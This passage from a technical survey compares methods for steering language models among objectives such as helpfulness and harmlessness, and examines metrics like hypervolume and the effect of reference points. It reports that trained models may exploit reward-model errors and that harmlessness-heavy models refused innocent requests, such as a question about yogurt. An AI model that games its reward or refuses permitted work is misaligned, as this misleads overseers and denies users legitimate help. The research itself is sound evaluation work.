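At inference, parameter averaging merges the experts once for each preference vector, and the merged model then runs like an ordinary one. Combining predictions is slower because every expert must process every token. A prompt-conditioned model processes only a few extra tokens. Its parameters are the same for all users, so a server can process requests with different preference weights in one batch.

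Adding an objective later usually means training another expert or retraining the conditioned model. Lee and colleagues tested whether changing the prompt could be enough. They prompted a MAESTRO model trained for harmlessness and helpfulness to balance humor and helpfulness instead, and did the reverse with a second model. The trained models covered most of a front on the new pair, with a range four to five times as wide as the base model's with the same prompts. Both pairs include helpfulness, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer.

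A model conditioned on preference vectors still takes substantial compute to evaluate. Testing it at 1,001 vectors on 400 prompts requires 400,400 responses, each scored on five objectives. Lee and colleagues used only 13 vectors for their three-objective fronts, rather than the 66 in a full grid, so they could have missed regions where the trade-off was poor. Even with two objectives at a time, Tsoi and Dönmez used about 267 of their study's 1,252 GPU hours to generate and score responses for evaluation.

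### Reusing a few trained models

A developer can also train a few models and reuse them for the weights in between. Tsoi and Dönmez tested this with Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF. They had models at helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and wanted trade-offs for 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For each target they tried two methods that need no further training:

1. Use the trained model with the nearest weight.
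2. Merge the adapters of the two neighboring models by averaging their parameters.

They then trained a MODPO model directly for each target as a comparison. The table gives average helpfulness (higher is better), then average harmfulness (lower is better).

| Target weight | Trained directly | Nearest model | Merged adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22 / 2.53 | −2.24 / −2.37 | −0.90 / −0.29 |
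| 0.3 | 1.24 / 5.54 | 0.99 / 2.10 | 1.41 / 4.37 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 / 7.94 | 2.42 / 5.82 | 3.51 / 8.09 |
| 0.7 | 3.54 / 10.58 | 4.47 / 9.86 | 5.09 / 10.86 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 / 11.97 | 5.80 / 11.76 | 6.81 / 12.42 |

Tsoi and Dönmez measured how far each reused model was from the directly trained one. Excluding the target of 0.5, the nearest of the six trained models differed by an average of 1.06 points in helpfulness and 2.32 in harmfulness, while merging gave differences of 1.11 and 1.18. With only three trained models to choose from, at weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, the nearest differed by 2.01 and 2.79. Merging was therefore closest overall, though not at every target. The 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero in five of ten comparisons for merging and two of ten for the nearest of the six models, but this doesn't establish that the models perform equally well.

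Part of merging's advantage depends on how ties are broken. Every target lies exactly halfway between two trained weights, and Tsoi and Dönmez always chose the lower one. Had they chosen the higher one, the nearest model's average differences would have been 2.10 in helpfulness and 0.78 in harmfulness. Merging would still have had the smallest combined difference, but its lead would have been about half as large. Merging was also tested only at the midpoint between two models.

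The directly trained models are a questionable standard as well. The model trained at a target of 0.6 was both more helpful and less harmful than the one trained at 0.7. The model trained at 0.8 likewise beat the one trained at 0.9 on both scores, and the model trained at 0.2 beat the one trained at 0.1. At 0.3, the merged model beat the directly trained one on both scores. Measuring distance from the directly trained models counts these improvements as errors. Each model had only one random seed, so variation between runs may explain the reversals.

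This weakens the conclusion that reuse doesn't consistently match direct training. The conclusion holds if a developer wants the exact behavior of one directly trained model, but for a good trade-off near the requested weights, merging did at least as well here in some cases. A new training run could easily turn out worse than the models already available.

### Four measures of coverage

Lee and colleagues summarize a front with four numbers. Let $J(w)$ be the average reward vector of the policy a method provides for preference vector $w$, and let $\mathcal{W}$ be the set of preference vectors in the evaluation.

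- **Hypervolume** is the size of the region dominated by the outcomes and bounded by a fixed reference point. Higher is better.
- **Inner product** is the average weighted reward, $\frac{1}{|\mathcal{W}|}\sum_{w \in \mathcal{W}} w \cdot J(w)$. Higher is better.
- **Minimum scalarized return** is the lowest weighted reward, $\min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} w \cdot J(w)$. Higher is better.
- **Preference gap** is the highest weighted reward minus the lowest. Lower is supposed to be better.

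In the running example with β = 0.1, helpfulness weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 give outcomes of (0.83, 0.15), (0.48, 0.48) and (0.15, 0.83). Measured from the origin, each outcome dominates a rectangle. The rectangles overlap, so we add up three vertical strips instead:

$$0.15 \times 0.83 \;+\; 0.33 \times 0.48 \;+\; 0.35 \times 0.15 \;\approx\; 0.34$$

The whole Pareto front of average rewards, the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), would have a hypervolume of 0.5.

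Hypervolume ignores which weights produced which outcome. Suppose a second model has learned the weights backwards, so that asking for more helpfulness makes it more harmless. A third model ignores the weights and always mixes the full answer A and the refusal B evenly. At the same three preference vectors, the metrics are:

| Model | Hypervolume | Inner product | Minimum return | Preference gap |
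|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the weights | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Follows them backwards | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Ignores them | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The backwards model ties for the best hypervolume, and the model that ignores the weights has the best minimum return and the best preference gap. Only the inner product ranks the three models sensibly. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the preference gap and interpret the gap together with the minimum return and the plotted front, but the minimum return has the same weakness in this example.

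The metrics also disagree in real experiments. When Lee and colleagues trained models to write summaries that were both good and faithful, Panacea had the highest inner product of the five methods in their table (0.67) and the lowest hypervolume (0.79). It also had the lowest minimum return and the largest preference gap, so it served some preference vectors very well and others badly. MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume but ranked third on the inner product. On BeaverTails, MAESTRO was best on all four metrics for both pairs of objectives. Its minimum return for harmlessness and helpfulness was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the next-best method. Minimum return is close to what MAESTRO trains for, since its adversary searches for weights with low rewards.

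A model can have a high hypervolume because it is better overall, even if users can't steer it. For example, the LambdaMix control with a fixed adapter mixture had a higher hypervolume than prompt conditioning, although changing the mixture after training barely affected its scores.

A wide range of outcomes doesn't guarantee a good front either. On mathematics problems with Qwen3.6-27B, expert routing varied accuracy by 77 percentage points and LambdaMix by 48. LambdaMix still had the higher hypervolume, 0.890 against 0.823, because most of the extra range from expert routing came from less accurate answers. He and colleagues measure diversity by the mean distance between pairs of outcomes, which can also increase when one outcome gets much worse.

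None of these metrics accounts for how far a policy has moved from the reference model. Lee and colleagues found that MAESTRO's fronts improved when they divided β by the number of objectives and raised the KL divergence target. They note that some of the gain may come from letting the model move further.

### Changing the reference point

The choice of reference point can reverse a hypervolume ranking. The table below compares the three outcomes from the running example with a set of only the two extreme policies, always A and always B.

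| Reference point | Three outcomes | Always A and always B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.34 | 0 |
| (−1.5, −1.5) | 5.08 | 5.25 |
| (−1.5, −1.5), helpfulness × 5 | 11.40 | 11.25 |

As with hypervolume maximization, the extreme policies add no area when the reference point is the origin, but they rank higher when it is farther away. Multiplying every helpfulness score by 5 with the reference point fixed reverses the order again. Rescaling the reference point along with the rewards would have increased all the hypervolumes by the same factor and kept the ranking the same.

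Lee and colleagues avoid the scaling problem by choosing the reference point from the data. For each objective, they take the lowest score of any method at any preference vector and subtract 10% of the range. The ranking therefore depends on which methods are compared. In the example, their rule puts the reference point at (−0.1, −0.1), which favors the three outcomes. If we add a third method with a policy that scores −1.3 on both objectives, the reference point moves to about (−1.5, −1.5). The ranking then favors the two extreme policies, although neither original method has changed.

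The other metrics don't need a reference point, but they add rewards together, so they depend on the rewards' units. Multiplying one reward by 5 can change the ranking on any of them. Adding a constant to one reward can also change the ranking by minimum return, just as it can change the max-min solution.

Hypervolumes from different papers are not comparable. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the best hypervolume is 10.59 for MAESTRO, 10.22 for MOC and 0.87 for LambdaMix, but these values can't be used to rank the methods.

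### Scoring with other reward models

Most of these experiments use the same reward models for training and evaluation, so a high score may partly reflect reward-model errors that the policy has learned to exploit. Lee and colleagues checked this by rescoring the existing responses for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO still had the best front on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. RiC's front collapsed on both datasets and fell well inside those of the methods trained with reinforcement learning.

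RiC learns from target scores in its prompts, and Lee and colleagues think this makes it dependent on the reward models that produced those scores. MAESTRO also optimizes specific reward models, but more of what it learned carried over to new reward models than with RiC.

The result for HH-RLHF is harder to interpret. With a high weight on harmlessness, the trained models refused innocent requests, such as a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness model rewarded these refusals but the new one penalized them, so the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's front got worse on both objectives. Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails the cleaner test because its prompts are harmful and a refusal is appropriate, so the problem didn't arise there.

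The yogurt example also shows that an objective's name can be misleading. A front that appears to trade helpfulness against harmlessness may partly trade helpfulness against needless refusal. The humor objective in the same experiments is the output of a classifier that favors short, casual replies over long explanations, so some of the conflict between humor and helpfulness is probably over length. The evaluation also limited all responses to 128 tokens, which left little room for the detailed answers that a helpfulness reward might favor.

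A second set of reward models is a useful check, but it can share biases with the first. Human ratings of the trained models would be stronger evidence. He et al. acknowledge this but, like Tsoi and Dönmez, use reward models instead.

### The same method in different papers

Developers of a new method usually run the comparisons themselves and have more reason to tune their own method than the methods they compare it with. Some rankings change when another team runs the experiment. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the table shows whether each conditioned method had a higher or lower hypervolume than the average of single-objective experts.

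| Method | Higher than averaged experts | Lower than averaged experts |
|---|---|---|
| Panacea | Its original paper | Lee and colleagues; Karouzos and Aletras |
| MOC | He and colleagues, who developed it | Karouzos and Aletras |
| RiC | He and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |

The experiments differ in their base models, data and reference points, and the entries for Karouzos and Aletras refer to Qwen3.5-9B. The reversals therefore suggest that a method's lead over a simple baseline may not hold in a different set-up, but they don't prove that any original result was wrong.

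Tuning is one likely reason. Lee and colleagues wrote their own version of Panacea because they had no code that ran in their setting. They tried three learning rates and chose the best on separate validation data, which is a reasonable effort but may not match the original. They also left out one step of Bone Soups because its published code tuned that step on data that overlapped with the training set. However, MAESTRO used the same training settings as the two methods that average experts, and it beat Bone Soups at all three learning rates they tested, which supports their result.

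The main comparison covers five seeds, which makes it more reliable than a single run, but the repeated measurements don't include MORLHF. The claim that one conditioned model matches or exceeds separate training is therefore supported by plotted fronts, without the same estimate of variation between seeds.

The study by Tsoi and Dönmez is closer to an independent test, since they didn't propose a competing training method. The study covers only MODPO, with one seed per model and two objectives at a time.

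Karouzos and Aletras provide evidence from newer and larger models, although they too were testing their own method. Their mathematics task doesn't depend on a learned reward model, because a program can check both the answers and the constraints. With Qwen3.6-27B, LambdaMix reached a hypervolume of 0.890, compared with 0.830 for five separate models trained with GDPO. These experiments also cover only two objectives and use one response per test prompt. It is much harder to test how well a single model can be steered among five objectives, where a grid has 1,001 points.
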